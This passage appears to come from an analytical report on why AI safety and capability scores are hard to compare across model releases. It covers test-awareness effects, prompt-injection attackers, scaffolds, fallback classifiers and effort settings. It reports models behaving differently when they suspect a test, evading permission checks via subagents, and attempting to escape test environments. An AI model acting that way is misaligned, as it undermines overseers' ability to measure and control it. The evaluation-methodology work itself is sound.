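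This is useful evidence that the main comparisons do not depend on one investigator's habits. But the check fails only if the two investigators find changes in opposite directions. The results would pass if one found a large deterioration and the other found no change, or if both found an improvement but one put it at five times the size.

For rare behaviour, the check can easily miss even a complete reversal. Suppose each investigator runs 1,300 sessions per model. One draws out deception in 1% of the old model's sessions and 2% of the new model's, and the other has the opposite effect. With yes-or-no scoring, each difference is about 2.1 standard errors, so each investigator has a 56% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. Both reach it only 31% of the time, and otherwise the reversal goes unnoticed. (The ten-point scores may be more sensitive. And since the check covered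 dozens of measures, frequent large reversals would probably have shown up somewhere.)

The two investigators also came from the same developer and may miss the same things. If neither creates a certain kind of opportunity to misbehave, both sets of results will make the tested model look safe in that respect. If each investigator also scored its sessions, as the captions indicate, the check tests investigation and grading together. A more inventive investigator could then produce the same score as the other because it also grades more leniently.

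An outside comparison partly fills this gap. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains, runs a similar audit with simulated users and tools. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran it with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as investigators, and with judges from three developers. On 346 scenarios, Opus 4.8 generally did at least as well as Mythos Preview, and it beat the other publicly available models on nearly every measure. So the favourable result for Opus 4.8 does not depend entirely on Anthropic's investigators and judges. But Petri has no real sandboxes, so it can't confirm the results from them.

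None of these comparisons measures drift over time. Both of Anthropic's investigators were current in May 2026, and the check did not compare them with the investigators from earlier cards. By September the company was using two variants of one model, Mythos 5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two different models. Mythos 5 was also the judge and one of the models compared. Replacing only one of the two investigators at each release would help, since the other would link the new audit to the last one. If results from the retained investigator showed no change while results from the new one showed a sharp rise, the new investigator would be the likely cause.

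### Models that recognise a simulation

Keeping the investigator unchanged would not fully solve the problem, because newer models may be better at noticing that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of sessions it takes to be real and 1% of those it suspects are tests, and it suspects a test in 30% of the investigator's sessions. If its successor behaves identically in each situation but suspects a test in 60% of those sessions, the observed rate falls from 3.1% to 2.2%, even though real users, who do not arouse that suspicion, would see no improvement.

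Anthropic checked how convincing its audit was by showing Opus 4.8 each transcript and asking at the end how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic test. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real Claude Code sessions. Anthropic had worked considerably to make the simulations realistic, and suspects that the model recognized them by subtle features of machine-written text. Opus 4.8 had more trouble with sandbox sessions that began with real work, but these consisted almost entirely of text from the real session, so they are weak evidence of how convincing an investigator would be over a long conversation of its own.

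The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. An investigator that could fool Opus 4.7 may therefore be less convincing to Opus 4.8.

More realistic sandboxes could have the opposite effect on scores. If the models behave worse when they believe the consequences are real, adding real tools would raise the observed rate of misbehaviour for an unchanged model. Anthropic also starts some scenarios from real sessions in which a model acted recklessly. Like any test built from one model's failures, these scenarios can put that model at a disadvantage. The Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 gives two reasons for using real sessions sparingly: they tie the audit too closely to one situation, and a transcript written by one model is unlike what another would have produced.

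It is still unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Opus 4.8's behaviour changed only modestly when Anthropic suppressed its internal signals of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites later figures from the November card for Mythos 5.2, for which an investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviewed audit transcripts and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

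By this measure, the audit is not an equally convincing test for all four models, but test awareness could make a model's choices either better or worse. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect on Mythos 5.2. Without one, nobody can adjust the audit scores for it.

### OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health

In a fixed test, every model answers the same prewritten conversation. This makes models easy to compare, but the user's later messages can't respond to what the model writes. If a model's first reply would calm a distressed user, the scripted user still escalates. OpenAI now also tests models with simulated users on self-harm, other mental health topics and emotional reliance. These users' messages depend on the model's replies, so the tests can reveal problems that develop only over a long exchange. The simulated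 users are adversarial, and OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had worse self-harm results in these tests than its predecessor, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, but experiments with real users did not reproduce the decline. OpenAI had not explained the discrepancy when it published the card. Both models appear in the same table, so a change of simulated user since an earlier card is an unlikely explanation, though several others remain possible.

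The deterioration could be real but limited to conversations that few real users have. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. If bad responses rose from 1 to 1.5 in every 10,000 real conversations, OpenAI would need about 400,000 conversations per model for the difference to reach two standard errors. OpenAI may well have had that many, but the card doesn't state the size of the experiment or the smallest increase the experiment could have detected.

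Safeguards outside the model could also have blocked some of the bad responses before they reached real users, in which case the model got worse without making the product worse.

Or the simulated user may have treated the two models differently. Suppose GPT-5.5 Instant tended to end the discussion quickly, while Sol asked follow-up questions. A simulated user instructed to press for harmful advice would treat each question as another chance to ask for it, whereas a real person in distress might just answer the question. Sol would then face more difficult messages than its predecessor, and its lower score would partly reflect the simulated user's persistence.

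OpenAI could test this last explanation by stopping the stored conversations of both models at the same points and asking each model to write the next reply. If Sol still did worse on identical openings, the difference would come from the model. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from how the conversations had developed. Sol's earlier replies could still be the cause, if they would lead real people into the same difficulties. Comparing the simulated user's messages with those of real users who received similar replies would help to check this.

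Until then, the online result is not a good reason to dismiss the offline one. The simulations test for rare failures with serious consequences, which an experiment on ordinary traffic is poorly suited to finding.

### Attackers trained on earlier models

Attackers in safety tests can also respond to the model. OpenAI's jailbreak test uses simulated attackers that try to get around a model's training to refuse. They probe, adapt and escalate over several turns. OpenAI is still revising the structure of this test and treats the results, including any deterioration, as directional rather than definitive.

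Some attackers learn from experience before the test begins. Gray Swan builds its attacker Shade with search, reinforcement learning and human insight. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones on the same 40 coding scenarios.

Keeping the attacker fixed avoids one source of drift, but it favours models the attacker was not trained against. Prompts chosen from one model's failures favour other models in a similar way. For example, an attacker trained against an old model might succeed in 20% of attempts on that model and 8% on an equally robust new one. The developer would then report a large fall in attack success even though robustness had not improved.

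The advantage is smaller for a successor that shares the training target's weaknesses. But training on the test scenarios gives Shade an advantage over real attackers, who don't know the exact deployment in advance. Its success rate can therefore overestimate everyday risk while underestimating what an attacker trained against the newest model could do.

All the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when it fell back to Opus 4.8, which further complicates the comparison. In the browser test, whose attacks testers first developed against Opus 4.7, figures from Anthropic imply that attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and about 0.9% of those that did not.

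This would be expected if attacks work best on close relatives of the model they were designed for. It does not prove that they do, because Opus 4.8 may be less robust, and the safeguards may have diverted the attempts that were most dangerous anyway.

A fairer method is to train a separate attacker against each model, with the same budget and starting point, and compare how well each one does against its target. This takes more resources and the attackers will differ, but each will have had the same chance to learn its target's weaknesses. Running every attacker against every model takes fewer resources and would at least show how much the results depend on which model an attacker was trained against.

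Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more diverse attacks. The upgrade changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Fable 5.1 had looked more vulnerable than Opus 5 to the original attacker, but the stronger one succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 91% against Opus 5. Anthropic published results from both attackers for the same four models and plans to use the stronger one as its main coding test. Readers of later cards can therefore compare new results with Fable 5.1's 57% instead of the 9% from the original attacker.

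## Changed agent scaffolds, tools and computing environments

A developer can change an agent's score by changing the scaffold or the computer the agent runs on, even if the scenarios, simulated users, grader and metric stay the same as in the last release. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changes scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model. By comparison, the best published score on that benchmark rose by 6 points in six months.

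### What each part of a scaffold does to a score

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the software around a model into six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking the work. Changes in how the software does these jobs can affect how often the agent succeeds and how often it breaks a rule.

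The simplest loop, called ReAct, has one model alternate between reasoning and acting. In other loops, one call to the model writes a plan, another carries it out and perhaps a third reviews the result. A reviewer may catch a mistaken deletion before it happens. But if the plan leaves out the user's instruction to keep the paid invoices, the call that carries out the plan may not include that instruction.

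Tools determine which actions an agent can take. An agent that can only list and move files can't permanently delete one. A command line lets it finish more tasks but also lets it delete the paid invoices, so its violation rate may rise even though the model is the same. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) with permission checks disabled. That violation can occur only in a scaffold that lets an agent start subagents. Other tools, such as one that moves files to a recoverable trash folder, make violations less likely.

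Extra tools can also reduce an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel, where an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to 2.

The wording of a tool's error messages can also affect an agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent has to fetch pages of trade records from a mock online service, clean them and submit them. GPT-4o always began by asking for page 0, although the pages were numbered from 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as worth retrying, just as it did for temporary faults. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o then tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the request for page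 0 several times, gave up and submitted no data. A clearer error message would probably have raised its score.

Once the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model to read, the scaffold has to drop or summarize part of it. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 both affected what the model could still see of its earlier work. Context handling can also affect how often an agent breaks rules. If the scaffold drops the oldest messages first, an instruction to ask before deleting anything may disappear after an hour of work, and the agent may then delete something without asking.

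Automatic retries protect an agent from temporary faults, but a scaffold can take over so much of the work that the choice of model hardly affects the score. ComtradeBench's original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models in it on one task, all seven submitted identical data and got a perfect score of 1. When the models had to do these jobs themselves, four still scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. Each score is an average of five runs. Retries can also cause violations, such as paying twice when the first payment went through but its confirmation never arrived.

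A scaffold also limits the steps, time and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that an agent can use. One ComtradeBench task required the agent to submit 750 records in a single message, at about 54 tokens each. The limit was 6,000 tokens for most models and 12,000 for reasoning models, which capped their scores at 0.26 and 0.46. Larger budgets raise success rates, but they also give an agent more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose an agent deletes a wrong file in 10% of the sessions that reach the clean-up stage. If 40% of sessions get that far with a 20-step limit and 80% with a 100-step limit, the higher limit doubles the violation rate from 4% to 8%.

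Finally, scaffolds differ in when they end a run. If a scaffold ends the run as soon as the model declares the task finished, a model that declares success too early fails. A scaffold that first runs the software's tests, and sends the agent back to work if they fail, gives the same model another chance. It also removes the false claim from the final report, which may be all that the grader reads. Requiring human approval can prevent a forbidden action, but it also adds a rule that the agent can break. Anthropic's behavioural audit measures how often models bypass such approvals, which they can do only if the scaffold requires them.

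### Experiments that change only the scaffold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues built three scaffolds and ran three models in each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks and could not shorten the context. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full one also made the agent check its work at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Every run had a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

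| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain from minimal to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold scores 10.5 points higher than GPT-5.4 in the minimal one. The scaffold accounts for 8.5 of those points, because GPT-5.4 scores that much higher in the full scaffold than in the minimal one. GLM-5.1 leads by 2 points when both models use the full scaffold, and GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 when both use the minimal one.

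All three models improved at each step, so the evidence that the scaffold affects scores is fairly strong. The evidence that it changes the models' ranking is weaker. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order reversed in six of nine cases, but if the models were equally good, chance alone would produce an average of 4.5 reversals. Some of the reversals also depend on very small gaps, such as Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, which amounts to one solved task in 200 attempts.

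The study also found that the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on the study's design, because the researchers chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. They do not claim that the ratio applies elsewhere.

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds (ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater) on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. He registered his hypotheses before collecting data. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions.

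That figure leaves out attempts hit by a software defect, which mostly affected Anthropic's models in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. On the easier questions, the defect widened the gap instead, and leaving out the affected attempts shrinks Opus 4.7's gap from 13 points to 3. A harness fault can therefore hide a scaffold effect in one part of a test and create one in another.

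The ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop. Chance would also produce some gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the scaffolds were equally good. This matters most for GPT-5.5, whose gaps were only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's two smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. The team of planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on those questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. Switching from ReAct to such a team would therefore change how the companies' models compare, as well as the general level of scores.

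Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on τ-bench, the customer-service test, using tasks that involve updating a shop's database. They changed only the setting that selects one of the benchmark's four scaffolds. Each model attempted the same 15 tasks once in each scaffold.

| Tasks solved out of 15 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
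| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o solved 10 tasks in its best scaffold and 6 in its worst, a difference of 27 points in success rate. It tied with Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But these differences amount to only a few tasks, and no model's best and worst results differ by a statistically significant amount. Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 tasks in its first run with the tool-calling scaffold and 13 in a repeat, so chance alone can change a result by as much as most of the gaps between models. All three models did worst with ReAct, which is the clearest pattern in the results. This is somewhat surprising, because ReAct continues after badly formatted tool calls that would end a run in the tool-calling scaffold.

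### How well rankings survive a change of scaffold

A larger analysis by Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, uses almost 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (It counts one model at two reasoning settings as two models.) The researchers estimate how far two scaffolds, picked at random, would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. With many tasks, their measure is approximately

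agreement = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold)]

The first variance measures how much the models' average scores across scaffolds differ. The second measures how much particular scaffolds help or hurt particular models relative to the other models. A scaffold that raises every model's score equally does not affect agreement, because it does not change the ranking.

Agreement ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the intervals don't overlap, so agreement probably does differ between the two benchmarks.

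Adding tasks does little to make the model ranking more reliable. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153 on Online-Mind2Web, which already had 300 tasks, and by no more than 0.10 on any benchmark. Adding scaffolds can help much more. If the two variances in the formula are equal, the reliability of a ranking from one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it uses. Averaging over four scaffolds divides the second variance by four and raises this limit to 0.8.

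The same leaderboards rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold with high reliability (0.935 to 0.994). A buyer can use them to see which product did better, but that doesn't establish which model is better.

A 2026 study by Ndzomga, as summarized by Starace, found that models' scores became harder to predict after a change of scaffold, but their order stayed stable. The study covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks.

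Both findings can be right, because agreement between rankings depends on which models are compared. A scaffold that favors one model can change the order of close rivals, but when the models range from weak to strong, most gaps between them are too large for that to happen. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend estimating reliability again whenever the set of models changes. Two successive releases from one developer are often close rivals, so a stable ranking across a whole leaderboard gives little assurance that a small gain between them would remain under a new scaffold.

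Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A model could therefore get the same total score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks, and an evaluator would notice only by comparing results task by task.

### Memory limits and unreliable servers

The amount of memory and processor time available to an agent that writes and runs software can affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, recommends how much of each to provide for every task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own servers, up to 6% of tasks failed because of server errors, and its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that the company's servers stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount,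 while the leaderboard's servers let tasks exceed it briefly.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource limits. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to server errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
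| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while server errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was also solving tasks it couldn't solve before. With more memory, it could install large software packages and run demanding tests.

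The effect of a memory limit depends on how a model approaches a task. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A new model that tends to install large packages could look worse than its predecessor on small servers and better on large ones.

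The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It has also seen success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its model service, but has not measured that effect.

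Resource limits might also change violation rates. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that models sometimes try to break out of their test environment when they can't complete the task inside it. If an evaluator moved the same tasks to computers with less memory or no internet access, some of the tasks would become impossible, and the number of escape attempts could rise even if the model hadn't changed.

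Server faults also partly explain why the same openly available model scores differently depending on which company hosts it. In Epoch AI's tests, some hosts rejected requests because of traffic limits, and others cut answers short. Hosts handled the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. An evaluator who tests a model in its first week may therefore underestimate it, then mistake the host's later repairs for an improvement in the model.

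### Safety classifiers and fallback models

When a product's safety classifiers pass flagged requests to an older fallback model, as Anthropic's do, a test of the product measures a mixture:

observed rate = r × F + (1 − r) × N

Here r is the share of runs that the fallback model answers, F is the violation rate in those runs, and N is the violation rate in the runs that the new model answers.

In the Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered 23% of the runs that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, including roughly half in coding scenarios and under 10% elsewhere. Anthropic found that the fallback replies were no easier to attack, but attacks succeeded in only one of the 1,653 fallback runs and four of the other 5,471. With so few successes, the two models' underlying attack success rates could still differ severalfold.

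The mixture had a large effect in the coding test with the stronger version of the attacker Shade. Attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 had answered about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which implies a success rate of almost 90% against Opus 4.8. If the classifier had flagged half as many requests, and Fable 5.1 had resisted every attack in the requests it answered, the published rate would have been about 28%. Anthropic could produce that apparent improvement by adjusting the classifier, without retraining either model. The share of requests that Opus 4.8 answers also depends on the attack, and was 95% with the earlier attacker.

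The same problem affects tests of capability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators who used the earlier Fable 5 through its API got a refusal whenever a classifier flagged a request. They could retry the request on Opus 4.8 as a fallback or count the task as a failure. The research company Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks.

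Suppose a new model would solve 80% of both flagged and unflagged tasks, and the fallback model would solve 60%. If classifiers flag 8% of tasks, the score is 78.4% when the fallback model answers them and 73.6% when refusals count as failures. Leaving out the flagged tasks would give 80%, but that is a fair estimate only if they are as hard as the rest. An older model without classifiers would lose no points under any of these rules, so the choice of rule can make a small gain look like a decline.

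The article describes a choice between two ways to evaluate Fable 5. A "pure" evaluation tries to measure the model alone, which is useful for tracking progress in the model. A "practical" one includes refusals and fallbacks, so its score reflects what customers will get. By September 2026 Anthropic required outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on. This protects against misuse during testing but makes new external results harder to compare with those from before the rule.

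### Violation rates under different scaffolds

The experiments on SWE-bench, GAIA and τ-bench measured success and did not report violations separately. τ-bench comes closest, because an agent that makes a wrong change to the database fails the task, but an agent that gives up without doing any harm gets the same score.

Anthropic's prompt-injection tests compare violation rates with and without one part of the software, the probes for injected instructions. The table gives the share of the stronger Shade attacker's attempts that succeeded, with the models' thinking enabled.

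| | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |

The probes cut the rate for Opus 5 by four fifths but the rate for Sonnet 5 by only one fifth. Sonnet 5 is by far the most robust model without the probes, but Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate with them. Each model faced only 40 scenarios, so the order of the top three with the probes may be partly due to chance. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 shrank from 71 points to about 2, a change much too large to be due to chance.

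If a developer had tested Sonnet 5 without probes and Opus 5 with them, it would have reported a slight improvement in the attack success rate, from 19.5% to 18.2%. But Opus 5 has the higher rate whether both models are tested with probes or both without. The product with probes may well have become safer, even though the model itself had become far easier to attack.

Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback models, using about 720 scenarios without real tools. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but does not fall back to other models. Anthropic attributes the difference to the fallback models sometimes answering requests that Mythos 5.1 would refuse. A safeguard can therefore raise the measured violation rate, although Anthropic notes that the fallback models, which are older, are also less able to help with anything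 dangerous.

A third study, by Gringras (2026) and described by Starace, points to smaller effects. It compared six models in four deployment configurations on safety benchmarks, with 62,808 results. The scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. This may not hold for agents with new tools, since a new tool can allow violations that no earlier test could record.

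An evaluator could measure how scaffolds affect violations by repeating the design of Zhang, Xu and colleagues. The evaluator would give several models the same tasks in several ordinary scaffolds and count unrequested deletions, ignored restrictions and bypassed approvals. They should record blocked attempts separately from completed violations, because a scaffold that blocks a forbidden command prevents harm but does not make the model less likely to try it.

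### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. Every model then gets the same tools and instructions, and nobody can raise one model's score by tuning its software to the test. Epoch AI also sees value in using leading products such as Claude Code when the aim is to find out how much the best systems can do.

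The choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the differences between leading models do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which the top six models scored within 4.9 points of one another using the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Critics of shared scaffolds argue that no scaffold is neutral. One that suits an older model's way of calling tools may hold back its successor, which makes the measured progress too small. The interface to the model can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own newer interface instead of the generic one. A low score in a shared scaffold is also poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a determined user would look for a better scaffold.

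When evaluators choose the best scaffold for each model, the score also reflects how hard they searched. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less effort on the rest. METR treats the results as lower bounds. If evaluators tune more carefully for each new release, the trend will overstate how much the models themselves have improved. A fair comparison would give every model, including old ones, the same tuning budget, but few developers have a commercial reason to do this.

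ARC Prize's score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other models that ran on that harness. The score with the adapter is better evidence of what Astra can do, but it supports a claim of progress over an older model only if that model had an equally suitable adapter.

The "best" scaffold is harder to define when measuring violations. The scaffold that completes the most tasks may also give the agent the most opportunities to break rules, while the one with the fewest violations may do so by blocking useful work. A test of everyday risk should use the scaffold that customers have. Anthropic ran its browser test in its Claude Cowork product, where attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with its strongest protection on. The configuration without safeguards is still useful for comparing models,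 although customers never have it because Cowork always runs the safeguard probes.

A developer that wants to change scaffolds between releases can run both models in both the old and new scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend this two-by-two design as the minimum, with everything else held constant. The developer can use the four scores to calculate the same-setup difference, the setup effect and the interaction. To limit the cost, it can run fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

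Even a scaffold shared across models changes over time. METR moved its tests to the Inspect framework and Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in 2026, so each organization's older scores come from a different setup than its newer ones.

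## Changed reasoning effort and system prompts

Changing the reasoning effort or the system prompt can change a model's score, even if the evaluator keeps the scaffold and computers from the last release. Developers adjust both settings for each new model, and many users never look at either.

### Effort as a point on a curve

If an evaluator runs one model at several effort levels and plots its score against the average number of tokens it used, the points form a curve that usually rises steeply and then flattens. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes effort levels as points that engineers pick along such a curve for each model. The product team then picks one as the default.

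An effort level affects how long an agent thinks and what it does, but it doesn't set a token budget. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort*, a model at low effort still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at a higher level. It also makes fewer and shorter tool calls.

Some models gain much more from extra reasoning effort than others. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites results on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, from Anthropic's Fable 5 card. Fable 5 scored roughly 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every level. Fable 5's lead was therefore about 6 points at low effort and 25 at maximum.

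More effort can also lower a score. Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum. Anthropic first reported this incorrectly and corrected it two days after publishing the card. Outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it overthought and did worse at higher effort levels. Sometimes scores fall because thinking counts towards the limit on a model's output. OpenAI warns that a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. An evaluator who raises the effort but keeps an old output limit may record empty answers as failures.

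### Matching two models

The meaning of "high" effort has changed even among Anthropic's own models. On Opus 4.5, high was both the default and the maximum, according to *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, a page in the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many models. Most newer Claude models have two levels above high. Anthropic also calibrated the levels differently for Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than on Sonnet 5.

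Let c be the computation a model uses at a given label, and f(c) the score it gets from that much computation. The difference between two models at the same label is then

f_new(c_new) − f_old(c_old) = [f_new(c_new) − f_new(c_old)] + [f_new(c_old) − f_old(c_old)]

The first bracket is what the new model gains from thinking longer than the old one did. The second compares the models at equal computation. In an invented example, the old model uses 10,000 tokens per task at high effort and scores 60%. The new model uses 20,000 at high effort and scores 66%, but it scores 58% when it uses 10,000. Its 6-point lead is an 8-point gain from extra thinking minus a 2-point deficit at equal computation.

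If the new model's tokens also cost twice as much, and its default is medium, the evaluator can choose between these comparisons:

| Match by | New model's setting | Tokens per task | New model's score | Difference from old model (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | High | 20,000 | 66% | +6 |
| Tokens | Medium | 10,000 | 58% | −2 |
| Cost | Low | 5,000 | 52% | −8 |
| Product default | Medium | 10,000 | 58% | −2 |

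Matching models by effort label is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret because the developer can redefine the label. Matching by tokens shows which model makes better use of the same amount of thinking, but what a token represents varies between models. All Things How, a how-to site, reports that the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7 can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. Larger models also use more computation per token.

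Buyers care about cost, and comparing models by cost per task can show progress that scores alone do not. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. But a price cut would also improve a model's result in this comparison, even if the model itself had not changed.

Comparing models at their product defaults comes closest to what most people get. When Claude Code's default was medium, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to show users they could change it, but most stayed on medium. But defaults change between releases. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 defaulted to xhigh, one level above high, from its launch in mid-April, while Anthropic set Opus 4.8 to high everywhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*,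 whereas earlier models default to medium. An evaluator who left the setting blank for GPT-5.1 and an earlier model would have compared a model that didn't reason with one that did.

Default settings also determine whether a model has access to its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 models do unless the developer chooses otherwise, while older models by default don't. This setting is one of the two behind the jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score.

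Running both models at several effort levels avoids having to choose one way of matching them. If the new model's curve lies above the old one's everywhere, the choice hardly matters. Fable 5 seems to be close to this case, since Anthropic says that its lower levels often beat earlier models at xhigh. If the curves cross, readers can't tell from a single published score. Comparing releases with thinking turned off is becoming impossible, because Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 do not let users turn it off and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning.

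### Low effort for safety, maximum for capability

For the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI ran its safety tests, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning effort it deploys, to reflect the vast majority of use. It ran its capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound on what the models can do.

Each effort setting suits what it is used to measure. Most people who ask ChatGPT about self-harm get a quick reply, so a safety score at maximum effort would describe behavior they rarely see. Someone trying to build a weapon would turn the effort up, so a capability score at low effort could understate the risk. But the two sets of results describe different configurations. If a subscriber moves ChatGPT's effort slider to the top, the card's capability results apply, but its safety scores were not measured at that setting.

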